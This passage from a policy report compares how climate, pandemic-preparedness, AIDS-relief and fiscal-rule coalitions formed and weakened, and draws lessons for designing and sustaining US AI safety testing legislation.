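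Bernauer and McGrath think people had already heard too many competing claims about climate change for a short text to persuade them. They advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main reason for action, because switching to another would divert money and attention from it. They also found that many participants who did not consider climate change a serious problem still supported government action on it. Similarly, people in the Engagious groups who were sceptical of AI catastrophe accepted specific AI rules.

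A field experiment by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*, had more encouraging results. Its online videos featured speakers whom Republicans might trust, including a retired Air Force general, an evangelical scientist and a former Republican congressman. The general described rising seas as a threat to military bases. Grist reports that the advertisers targeted conservatives in the middle of the range of beliefs about climate change.

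The researchers randomly chose which postal areas in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia, would receive the videos for a month in 2019. People in the chosen areas received an average of about seven videos. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas that didn't receive the videos. The Journalist's Resource gives these figures for the 540 Republicans surveyed.

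| Share of Republicans who agreed | Areas without the videos | Areas with the videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

With about 270 Republicans in each group, a simple comparison can't rule out chance as the cause of the gap in the top row, but the other gaps are harder to attribute to chance. The largest gap was in beliefs about harm to future generations, which are close to the moral case for long-term policy.

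The videos had to compete with everything else people saw online, so this is a more realistic test than asking people to read a text. But it measured beliefs rather than support for a law, and it didn't show how long the effects lasted. The general's video also combined a trusted speaker with a security argument, so we can't tell which persuaded people. Together with Bernauer and McGrath's results, the test suggests that climate advocates should focus more on finding a credible speaker than on finding a new argument. For an AI law, that speaker might be a retired general or a pastor.

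### Where AI is different

Officials can measure power plants' sulphur emissions in tons, cap them and let companies trade allowances, but AI danger has no such unit. Two models on the same side of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's computing threshold may differ greatly in what they can do. The British Act shows that such a unit helps. Only its part on cutting emissions has a single number that everyone can check, and according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI, that part has led to more concerted action than the part on adapting to climate change.

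The cost-benefit case for AI safety is weaker for the same reason. Reagan's economists had estimates of skin cancer to work from, but analysts of AI risk have no agreed probability of harm.

Chemical companies could also replace CFCs with another product that did the same job. A developer barred from building a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell to customers who want one. Testing requirements are more like the acid rain programme, since companies can keep selling their product after paying to make it safer. The climate cases are therefore more encouraging for testing laws than for a pause.

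AI safety laws have one advantage over climate laws because they would not raise household bills. Engstrom (2026) notes that most citizens are reluctant to accept costly climate policies, especially taxes that increase their overall burden. Opponents of AI rules would have to object to lost growth or a lost lead over China, which may bother voters less than higher bills.

Timing is a bigger problem for AI. British campaigners needed more than three years to turn a draft into the Climate Change Act, which set carbon budgets 12 years ahead. Governments could wait for scientists to confirm the damage to the ozone layer before tightening the Montreal Protocol. If AI systems become dangerous quickly, legislators might not get a chance to strengthen a weak first law.

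Senate rules would protect an American AI testing law better than they protected the clean-energy credits. Democrats created the credits through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, and Republicans could cut them the same way. Repealing a duty to test AI models would normally take 60 Senate votes, as long as the filibuster survives. Opponents could still weaken the law by cutting the budget of the office that runs the tests.

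## Pandemic preparedness and AIDS relief: support that held and then weakened

Two American health programmes won support from both parties with different arguments. Supporters of the pandemic preparedness law mainly cited threats to Americans from terrorism and disease, while supporters of AIDS relief mainly cited a duty to save lives abroad. Congress renewed both laws with little dissent until parts of both expired in September 2023.

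### Bioterrorism and the preparedness law

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Congress passed a law on bioterrorism the next year and built on it in 2006 with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) mentions the hurricanes of 2005 and fears of a bird flu pandemic, alongside terrorism, as reasons for the 2006 act. Reviews at the time found that state and local health departments were not ready to detect a deadly outbreak quickly.

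The 2006 law put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies finish developing vaccines and drugs for emergencies and then buys them. Companies need governments as customers because hardly anyone else wants to buy products such as smallpox vaccine. The law also renewed grants to hospitals and health departments.

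A stockpile or a disease-tracking system is useful whether an outbreak comes from a farm or a terrorist attack, so legislators worried about al-Qaeda and legislators worried about flu could vote for the same clauses.

Each renewal followed an outbreak. In 2013, after the swine flu pandemic, Congress added measures for children, whom the virus had hit hardest. In 2019, after Ebola and Zika, it added programmes on infectious disease. Anna Eshoo, the lead House Democrat on the law, recalled in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2023) that earlier renewals had passed by voice vote and under a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote in the House.

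### What COVID-19 changed

This agreement initially survived COVID-19. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which amended parts of the preparedness law and added programmes that agencies had started during the pandemic.

Eshoo had been drafting the full renewal, due by September 2023, with three senior Republicans since November, and their joint request for ideas drew more than 250 responses. But the talks broke down over whether to give the Food and Drug Administration new powers to deal with drug shortages, which Republican leaders considered outside the law's scope. Axios (2023) reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, blamed the Republicans' far right, while the Republican lead, Richard Hudson, accused Democrats of "acting like extremists".

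That was mostly an ordinary dispute over business regulation. COVID-19 mattered more directly in the bills on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. Axios (2023) described them as partly a response to the CDC's conduct during the pandemic, and the House committee approved them on party lines. Republicans elsewhere also wanted limits on the agencies. Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, called for "guardrails around emergency powers", although it advised Congress not to use the renewal to overhaul the CDC.

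A day after the House committee split, the Senate health committee approved its own version by 17 votes to 3, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. The Senate version covered drug shortages, the subject that had divided the House. Much of the discussion was about Senator Rand Paul's proposal to ban federal money for gain-of-function research in China, meaning experiments that give a virus new abilities. The committee rejected the proposal, but most Republicans still backed the bill. COVID-19 had left some Republicans resentful of the agencies that run preparedness programmes, but it hadn't turned the party against preparedness.

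In December 2024, a spending bill included a PAHPA renewal that drew on the House and Senate versions. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) explains that Congress removed the renewal and many other provisions after members of Trump's transition team objected to the size and scope of the whole bill.

The lapse did limited damage because most of the expired provisions authorised spending, and Congress can fund a programme without current authorisation, as it did for several of these. Seven other provisions stop working when they expire, including the power to appoint emergency medical staff directly. Congress has kept extending them for short periods, most recently to 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026).

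On 24 November 2026 the Republican Neal Dunn and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced another full renewal. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), Dunn cites Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions, and calls biodefence critical to national security. Trahan cites measles and flu and says preparation "saves lives". Twenty years on, the security argument can still attract a Republican sponsor. But the current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

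### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

Politicians could let the law drift partly because voters rarely punish them for neglecting preparedness. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, who studied floods, storms, earthquakes and fires. They combined federal spending records with results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 in almost every American county. Their basic model was:

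incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a coastal county's exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect removes national swings. The remaining variation shows whether a county moved towards the president's party when it received more money than usual in the three years before an election. Healy and Malhotra measured damage and spending per person on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous disasters would not dominate the results.

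Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain, and the estimate is precise enough that a gain even a fifth as large is unlikely. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not collective help such as clearing debris.

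Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. In the model for damage, 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105 per cent. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so 0.105 per cent of it is about $49 million.
2. Preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so 1 per cent of it is $6.7 million.
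3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $7.37 saved in one term for each extra dollar.
4. Savings continue in later terms but shrink, because prevention works wear out and money today could earn interest. Adding them up gives about $15.

Statistical uncertainty puts the plausible range at roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project may be less valuable if governments do the most urgent ones first. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

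The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a later study, from 2022, which concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Another study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), suggests that opponents lack information about preparedness, not experience of disasters. These findings can be consistent with the election results, since people may support preparedness when asked about it and still not base their votes on it.

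A disaster can make voters care about preparedness for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is too large for that difference alone to explain.

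Testing AI models is preparedness in this sense, and voters receive no payments from it. Politicians can therefore expect little reward for continuing to fund a testing office once interest in the last incident has faded. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after 2001 as an exception, probably because passengers could see it.

### A moral case for AIDS relief

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) pays for HIV treatment and prevention, mostly in Africa. George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, when few Africans with HIV could get the drugs that were keeping Americans alive.

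Evangelical Christians had helped prepare Republicans to support AIDS relief. In February 2002 the preacher Franklin Graham, who runs a relief charity, held a conference on AIDS in Washington. Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative who had long opposed spending on the disease, said there that he was ashamed he had done so little. Bush also appealed to duty. The Bush Center (2026) sums up his appeal as the belief that "to whom much is given, much is required", but also describes the national interest as a founding idea of the programme. The House approved the bill by 375 votes to 41.

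Social conservatives also got a clause they wanted in the 2003 law, which called for spending a fifth of the money on prevention, and at least a third of that on programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. In 2008 Congress replaced the abstinence quota with a call for "balanced funding" and a report whenever less than half of the prevention money in a badly affected country went to abstinence, fidelity and similar programmes. Legislators could bargain over this moral clause because it contained a percentage. The 2008 law also authorised $48 billion over five years for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, up from $15 billion in 2003, according to KFF's *An Update on PEPFAR Reauthorization*.

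*Washington Memo* (2023) notes that the next two renewals, in 2013 and 2018, passed by voice vote or unanimous consent. KFF's *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) reports the programme's own estimate of 26 million lives saved, at a cost of just over $130 billion. That is about $5,000 per life, though the total includes American payments to an international fund that also fights tuberculosis and malaria.

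### How abortion divided the coalition

An amendment that Helms sponsored in 1973 already barred American aid money from paying for abortions. In May 2023, 31 anti-abortion groups asked that PEPFAR also refuse money to any organisation that provides or promotes abortion, as National Catholic Register's *US Pro-Lifers Fight to Explicitly Exclude Abortion-Related Groups From Global AIDS-Relief Program* reports. This rule, the Mexico City Policy, dates from the Reagan years. Trump expanded it in his first term, and Joe Biden revoked it in January 2021.

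Representative Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, took up the demand in Congress. He had led the effort to renew PEPFAR in 2018, when Trump's version of the rule was in force. The rule's later absence may explain why Smith changed position, but it can't fully explain the dispute, because the rule was also not in force in 2013, when Congress renewed the programme without a fight. One difference from 2013 is that the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. *Washington Memo*, which supports abortion rights, says abortion then became an issue in almost every area of policy.

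In a September 2023 House speech, Smith (2023) called PEPFAR's purpose "noble" and supported another year of funding, but argued that promoting abortion would compromise it. The Family Research Council (2023), a Christian conservative group, also acknowledged the State Department's claim that PEPFAR had helped 25 million people, but accused the Biden administration of misusing the programme. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, replied that opponents had produced no evidence of a link to abortion. Religious conservatives were divided too, and the Daily Signal's *Christian, Pro-Life Groups Push to Reauthorize Biden's 'Reimagined' AIDS Program Promoting Abortion* criticised those who still wanted a renewal.

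House Republicans refused to pass a five-year PEPFAR extension without new restrictions, and some provisions expired on 30 September 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *PEPFAR Gets One-Year Renewal After Abortion Fight* (2024). The two sides compromised in March 2024 by renewing the provisions for one year. Most of PEPFAR is permanent law, so the program kept running. Some provisions had also lapsed for over two months in 2018, well before the abortion fight.

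### What happened in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's administration did far more damage to PEPFAR than the lapse had. In January 2025 it froze foreign aid, including HIV treatment. *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission* (Kent, 2026) describes a paediatrician in Tanzania who was introducing new treatments for children when a caller told her to stop work. A waiver in February allowed treatment, testing and measures to protect babies, but excluded most other prevention.

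The administration then closed the U.S. Agency for International Development, which had handled 60 per cent of PEPFAR's direct aid. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026) found that officials had terminated 71 per cent of the agency's 379 global health awards that included HIV work. Respondents to a survey of almost 170 PEPFAR-funded organisations reported that more than 1,700 HIV service sites had closed. About as many people were on treatment in late 2025 as a year earlier, but far fewer were starting it.

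Congress kept voting for the money, including $6 billion for 2026, but could not make the administration spend it as before. Lawsuits have helped little.

The administration also changed the argument. Its *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) promises to use health aid to make America "safer, stronger, and more prosperous". Under the strategy, the United States signs agreements with individual countries and reduces its funding over time. Congress has asked for a plan to hand PEPFAR over to those countries by 2030, according to Johnson (2026). The Bush Center (2026) reports that a House spending bill for 2027 would cut direct HIV aid by 8 per cent.

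Brookings' *The new "America First Global Health Strategy" could erode years of progress* (2026) argues that aid now depends on geopolitical deals rather than countries' needs. That is a substantive change, but the new argument probably didn't cause the cuts, since the administration had frozen the programme eight months before publishing the strategy.

### Why both coalitions weakened

| | Pandemic preparedness | AIDS relief |
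| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading argument | Security | Moral duty |
| First law | 2006 | 2003 |
| Multi-year renewals | 2013, 2019 | 2008, 2013, 2018 |
| Main House disputes in 2023 | Drug shortages, the CDC, funding levels | Money for groups linked to abortion |
| Renewal since then | Short extensions of seven provisions | One year, expired March 2025 |

The preparedness law fared no better than PEPFAR in 2023 and has gone longer without a full renewal, which is evidence against the idea that security arguments protect laws better than moral ones. The argument first made for each law may still have affected how its coalition split. Funding levels and drug rules are easier to bargain over than complicity in abortion, and negotiators did produce a combined preparedness text in 2024, though it never became law.

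The loss of champions explains little of what happened in 2023. The preparedness law's Republican author, Senator Richard Burr, had retired, and Patty Murray no longer chaired the Senate committee (Serebrov, 2023). Yet that committee still approved the renewal by a wide margin, while the House committee split even though Eshoo was still in place. Smith, who had championed PEPFAR in 2018, was also still in Congress, but he was now leading the opposition.

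Existing party disputes fit the events of 2023 better. Abortion divided PEPFAR's supporters, and arguments about regulation and the CDC divided the House over preparedness. The Senate committee's vote shows that such disputes need not stop a bill, but House Republicans had a narrow majority, so a few determined members could hold up a deal.

The most important change in 2025 was in the Republican leadership. Although a Republican president had founded PEPFAR, the one now in office was hostile to foreign aid in general. Most Republicans in Congress did not vote to end the programme, but their support for its budget did little to protect it from him.

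An AI testing law could run into both problems. If a federal office tested whether models can help people make bioweapons, and critics accused it of also testing the models' political opinions, the law would become part of an older fight about censorship, whatever argument its sponsors had used. The sponsors could reduce that risk by listing the harms the office may test for. Protecting the law from a hostile president is harder, because a president can leave posts empty and cancel contracts. Duties that state attorneys general or injured people could enforce in court would depend less on who runs the federal government.

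## Fiscal rules: how parties agreed to bind themselves

Supporters of AIDS relief and pandemic preparedness had to keep asking Congress to renew their laws. Rival parties have sometimes agreed instead on a limit to government borrowing that would bind whichever of them governed next. This is an example of a fiscal rule, a long-lasting limit, usually a number, on how much a government may borrow, owe, spend or tax. In *Do fiscal rules matter?* (2024), Brändle and Elsener of the Swiss finance ministry report that more than 100 countries had at least one fiscal rule by 2021.

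Governments are tempted to borrow because voters notice a new benefit sooner than the tax that will pay for it, and many of those who will pay are too young to vote. Parties that distrust each other have another reason to want a fiscal rule, because it restrains their opponents.

### How the Swiss debt brake works

Swiss voters put a "debt brake" into their constitution in 2001, with 85 per cent in favour, according to the American Swiss Foundation's *The Swiss Debt Brake*. Since 2003 it has set a ceiling on federal spending each year:

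spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend GDP ÷ expected GDP)

Trend GDP is what the economy would produce in a normal year. The fraction, called the cyclical factor, falls below 1 in a boom and rises above 1 in a recession. Suppose trend GDP is 800 billion francs and the government always collects a tenth of actual GDP in revenue.

| Billion francs | Boom year | Normal year | Recession year |
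| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected GDP | 824 | 800 | 776 |
| Expected revenue | 82.4 | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| Cyclical factor | 0.971 | 1 | 1.031 |
| Spending ceiling | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Surplus or deficit | +2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

The government can spend 80 billion francs in each of the three years. It can't spend the extra revenue from the boom, but it doesn't have to cut anything in the recession. Actual adjustments are often smaller. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) puts the factor for 2027 at 1.007, because the economy is running 0.7 per cent below capacity. That permits a deficit of 653 million francs, and the budget uses all but 185 million of it.

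If the government overspends, officials record the excess in a special account and later budgets have to make it up. In an emergency, Parliament can approve extra spending if a majority of all members in each chamber agrees, and later surpluses go towards paying off that spending. Parliament used this power to pay for measures related to COVID-19 and refugees from Ukraine.

### Interest bills and children's debts

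Switzerland, Sweden, Germany and the United States all adopted fiscal rules after debts or deficits alarmed politicians, but some of these rules are harder to escape than others.

| Country | Rule | What opened the way | How politicians can get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Constitutional limit on spending, 2001 | Rising debt in the 1990s | Majority of all members in both chambers, with repayment later |
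| Sweden | Targets for the budget balance and spending, late 1990s | Economic crisis of the early 1990s | A new agreement between the parties |
| Germany | Constitutional limit on borrowing, 2009 | Recession, and a coalition with two-thirds of the seats | Emergency vote, or two-thirds of both chambers to change the rule |
| United States | Ordinary laws of 1985, 1990 and 2010 | Large deficits | A clause in any new law |

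The economic argument was mostly about interest on government debt. Kaspar Villiger, the Swiss finance minister who put the debt brake to voters, was dealing with a decade of rising debt and interest payments. When Peer Steinbrück, Germany's Social Democratic finance minister, backed a debt brake in 2009, interest was the second-largest item in the federal budget.

American presidents made the moral argument most plainly. Ronald Reagan complained in his 1981 inaugural address that deficits were "mortgaging our future and our children's future", and George H. W. Bush said something similar on television in October 1990. German and Swedish leaders appealed more to thrift and independence. Angela Merkel told her party in 2008 that any Swabian housewife knew you could not live beyond your means for ever, though she was talking about the banking crisis. Göran Persson, the Social Democrat who cut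 Sweden's deficit in the 1990s, titled his book about it *Whoever Is in Debt Is Not Free*.

Bush defended his 1990 budget deal, a compromise that included tax rises, by arguing that debt wrongs children. He could use a moral argument for a compromise because a deficit can be reduced by a larger or smaller amount. Some people who saw debt as a wrong done to children still refused to compromise, as Ryan's research on moral conviction might lead us to expect, and most Republicans in both chambers voted against the deal.

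Opponents of strict limits can appeal to the same duty, since children also inherit a country's railways and schools, or the lack of them. Brändle and Elsener find that fiscal rules don't generally reduce public investment, although very rigid ones can, especially while a government is cutting its deficit.

### How defence spending loosened the rules

In 2025, parties in Germany and Sweden changed their fiscal rules to pay for defence. Germany's debt brake had limited new borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP, as Courthouse News explains. Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats, who had just won an election, and the Social Democrats wanted to borrow hundreds of billions of euros, which required changing the constitution. Euronews (2025) reports that the far left and far right could have blocked the change once the new parliament met on 25 March, so Merz held the vote in the old one a week earlier.

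Even there, the two parties needed the Greens, who secured €100 billion of a new infrastructure fund for climate policy. The change passed by 513 votes to 207, 24 more than it needed. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Germany can now borrow for any spending on defence, intelligence, cybersecurity and civil protection above 1 per cent of GDP. The exemption has no overall cap, so if Germany spends 3 per cent of GDP on these areas, two-thirds of that spending falls outside the debt brake.

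Swedish parties loosened their budget rule in two steps. They had aimed for an average surplus of a third of 1 per cent of GDP. In October 2024, six parties agreed to lower the target to a balanced budget from 2027, to leave more money for defence and neglected infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Sweden to Change Budget Rules to Allow More Government Spending* (2024). The following June, all eight parties in parliament signed the Swedish Government's *Annex 1. Agreement on the fiscal policy framework* (2025), which lets the government miss the new target to pay for rearmament and aid to Ukraine.

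The Swedish exemption is much tighter than the German one. Borrowing for defence can't exceed 300 billion kronor, though aid to Ukraine doesn't count towards that limit. The exemption covers only 2026 to 2034, and the budget must balance again by 2035. In the agreement, the parties defend these limits on economic grounds, saying that interest rates depend on confidence in the framework, and never mention children or future generations.

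Sweden's parties had preserved their agreement partly by loosening the limits on themselves, and the country's watchdogs still objected. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Risk of inadequate budgetary discipline and unsustainable public finances* (2025) recommended lowering the target for the whole budget instead of exempting chosen items, because exemptions make it harder to weigh all spending together. The Swedish Fiscal Policy Council, which monitors the rules, saw continued broad support for them but warned that politicians' respect for them was at risk.

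### American rules and their waivers

Congress passed its first modern deficit rule, the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, in 1985 while raising the legal limit on the national debt. Two Republican senators and a Democrat sponsored the act, which set deficit targets that fell to zero in 1991 and required automatic spending cuts if Congress missed one. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and still missed them badly. The 1990 deficit was about $221 billion, against a revised target of $100 billion, partly because of a weak economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks.

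By 1990 the automatic cuts would have been larger than either party could accept, which helped push Bush and congressional Democrats to negotiate. Their law that year replaced the deficit targets with a pay-as-you-go rule. Congress no longer had to make up for deficits caused by a weak economy, but it had to offset the cost of any new law that cut taxes or expanded benefits. A strong economy contributed a lot to the budget surpluses of 1998 to 2001. Congress then lost interest in the rule, erased the record of costs it had not offset, and let the rule expire in 2002.

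A Democratic Congress revived pay-as-you-go in 2010. Officials keep a running total of what new tax and benefit laws will cost. A positive total at the end of a session is supposed to trigger automatic cuts, but those cuts have never happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) calculates that between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept about $17 trillion off the ten-year total or erased it afterwards. The largest exclusions were for a 2012 tax deal under Barack Obama, Trump's 2017 tax cuts and the 2020 pandemic relief law. In November 2025, the law that ended a long government shutdown reset the total to zero, erasing another $4.4 trillion.

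Democrats and Republicans have cooperated for fifteen years to avoid the rule, because its cuts would have hit popular programmes such as Medicare and each party expected to need a waiver of its own.

### Do rules change budgets?

Countries with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, but prudent countries may be more likely to adopt rules. Suppose that, with or without a rule, careful voters in one country would keep the deficit at 1 per cent of GDP, and less careful voters in another would let it reach 3 per cent. If only the careful country adopts a rule, the rule will appear to have cut the deficit by 2 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

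*Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) examined how much this problem distorts the research. It used a meta-regression, which treats the results of earlier studies as data and tests whether they depend on the methods used. Before any adjustment, the 30 studies showed that rules restrain budgets, by about 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of GDP according to Brändle and Elsener. But the effects were weaker in studies that used methods such as natural experiments to account for prudent countries being more likely to adopt rules. There were also signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. After adjustment for both problems, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the average study exaggerates how well rules work, though they may still have some effect.

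The most convincing natural experiment comes from Italy, where the central government imposed limits on municipal budgets in 1999 and relaxed them in 2001 for municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. *The economic consequences of fiscal rules* (Potrafke 2023), a survey partly funded by a German pro-market group, describes a comparison of municipalities just above and just below that threshold. Deficits rose by around 30 per cent over four years in those with relaxed limits. Differences in prudence can't easily explain this, because the municipalities didn't choose their rules. But the result may not apply to national parliaments, which can change the rules that bind them.

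The design of a rule also seems to matter. In a study of 142 countries that Brändle and Elsener summarise, researchers used neighbouring countries' rules to separate the effect of having a rule from the effect of a country's own prudence. After this adjustment, rules in general made no detectable difference, but moving from a weak design to a better one improved the budget balance by 0.6 per cent of GDP.

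A crisis can make it possible to adopt a fiscal rule, but it may not be the best time to write one. The World Bank's *Five findings on fiscal rules in EMDEs* summarises an analysis of 57 adoptions in a sample of 116 economies. Governments that adopted rules in good economic times made gains that tended to last. Those that adopted them in bad times often did no better than governments without rules, and the World Bank suggests they may have rushed. The Swiss vote came years after the worst of the 1990s slump. The risk of rushing is another reason for AI safety advocates to have a bill drafted before an accident creates demand for one.

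### What kept parties in the agreement

A party can accept a limit on borrowing without changing its view on the size of government. The left can still raise taxes and spend the money, and the right can still cut both. Each gives up only the option of making later taxpayers pay, and gets the same promise from its opponents. The limits can also work in both directions, as in the Swiss formula. Under the Swedish Government's *The Fiscal Policy Framework* (2025), ministers must explain themselves to parliament if public debt is more than five percentage points above or below 35 per cent of GDP.

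Fiscal rules don't generally seem to make parties agree more. Brändle and Elsener describe a study of party manifestos from 185 elections, which found little sign that rules narrowed or widened the distance between parties.

Escape clauses help because no party will accept a limit that could stop it from responding to a war or a pandemic. But an escape clause also needs conditions that make it hard to use. A Swiss government that uses one must win an absolute majority and repay the money from later surpluses. Changing the German rule required a two-thirds vote in parliament, so the Greens were able to get €100 billion in exchange for their support. In the US Congress, the majority that passes an expensive law can usually exempt it from the fiscal rules in the same text and never has to repay the money. Potrafke describes a theoretical model in which strict rules reduce debt in polarised countries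 because they give the opposition something to bargain with. The German vote and the American deal of 1990 both fit this model.

Independent monitors make it harder to break a rule quietly. According to Brändle and Elsener, having a budget watchdog is not in itself linked to better budgets, but watchdogs seem to help when they are independent, check compliance with the rules, assess forecasts and get media attention. American officials published the total cost of new laws, but Congress still erased the totals.

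Public support probably matters most in Switzerland, where politicians would need another popular vote to remove the debt brake. Sweden relies more on habit. An all-party commission reviews the framework every second electoral period, or about every eight years, so a party that dislikes the target can try to change it without abandoning the system. Four countries are too few to show which feature matters most, but the American record suggests that limits and monitors achieve little when lawmakers can waive the rules without consequence.

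### What an AI law could copy

The switch from Gramm–Rudman–Hollings to pay-as-you-go is probably the most useful precedent for AI. Congress could control which laws it passed but not the deficit. Similarly, a legislature can't promise to keep harm from AI below a certain level, but it can require developers to complete certain tests and check that they did.

Sponsors could also copy the Swedish exemption. Security arguments loosened the German and Swedish rules, and they will come up in AI policy too, when a developer or a general says that testing must not delay a model the country needs against China. A law could let the president waive a test for 90 days in a defined emergency, limit the number of waivers, and require Congress to vote on any extension. Without such a clause, the first emergency might produce an open-ended exemption like Germany's.

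A monitor would need to be independent of the office that runs the tests, with a right to see that office's data and a duty to publish. The right to data matters because many budget watchdogs report getting figures late from governments. Regular all-party reviews could raise or lower the computing threshold, giving both safety campaigners and developers a reason to take part. AI changes much faster than public debt, so the reviews would have to happen every year or two. Under the Swedish approach, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would continue until the parties agreed to change it, instead of expiring after seven years.

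The United States can't protect a fiscal rule the way Switzerland does, because it has no national referendums and a constitutional amendment needs approval from three-quarters of the states.

### Why AI harms are harder to limit than deficits

Even a law's effect on the deficit can be disputed. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* puts the cost of Trump's 2025 tax and spending law at about $3.4 trillion. The White House Office of Management and Budget assumes that earlier tax cuts would have continued anyway, so its *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) says the law saves $1.4 trillion. Still, both sides can eventually look up how much the Treasury borrowed, whereas there will be no such record of how much danger a testing law removed.

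Evasion is also harder to detect under AI rules than under fiscal rules. In 2022 the German government paid for extra defence spending from a special fund outside the normal budget, but the borrowing still added to the national debt. An AI developer could train a model just below the computing threshold and then improve it by other means, and the added danger might not show up until something went wrong.

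AI policy also has no close equivalent to repayment, which makes the Swiss escape clause safe. A government that borrows too much in an emergency can run surpluses later, but if a developer publishes the weights of an untested model during one, nobody can recall every copy. An AI law should therefore allow fewer exceptions than a budget rule, and might limit them to models that stay on secure government computers.

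Lenders also give parties a reason to keep a fiscal rule that has become inconvenient. Potrafke cites studies in which countries with lax rules paid over 1.5 percentage points more interest than countries with strict ones, though prudence may explain part of that gap too. When Finnish parties agreed on a debt brake in 2026, Jani Mäkelä of the right-wing Finns Party said the limits "come from outside", from the EU or from credit rating agencies, according to the Helsinki Times' *Parties back 8-11bn debt brake plan, Left Alliance opts out*. No outsider charges the United States more for having weak AI laws, although insurers might one day charge developers more for untested models.

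## Which arguments have gathered votes for AI bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not required anyone to test a frontier model, although Republicans and Democrats had jointly sponsored several bills that would have. The AI measures that won the biggest majorities were about fake sexual images, children and the powers of the states.

Those majorities are much stronger evidence of support than sponsorship. Any member can sponsor a bill, and only a few in every hundred become law. A committee vote is better evidence, because the chair has to find time for it. A floor vote is better still, unless the AI clause is a small part of a bill that members want for other reasons.

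| Measure | Main arguments for it | Cross-party support on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Protecting women and girls from fake sexual images | House 409–2; now law |
| Removing a ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Child safety, artists' rights, states' rights | Senate 99–1 |
| GAIN AI Act on chip exports, 2025 | National security, American buyers first | Senate 77–20, inside the defence bill; later dropped |
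| Thune–Klobuchar bill, 2023–24 | Innovation and accountability | Committee approval |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | Security, jobs, civil liberties | Sponsors |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, 2025 | Jobs | Sponsors |
| CHATBOT Act, 2026 | Child safety | Sponsors |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch bill, 2026 | Security | Sponsors |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Catastrophic risk, clear rules, American leadership | Sponsors |

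The table seems to show that moral arguments win more votes, but the measures that did best also required the least of AI developers. The Take It Down Act puts duties on people who post images and on the websites that host them. The 99–1 vote left state laws in place and created no new duties.

### What has become law

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

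This is the best example of a moral argument helping to produce an AI law with penalties, but supporters had other advantages. Teenage victims could describe what had happened to them, so the argument didn't depend on a forecast. The first lady's support showed Republicans which side to take. Frontier developers also had little to lose from the law.

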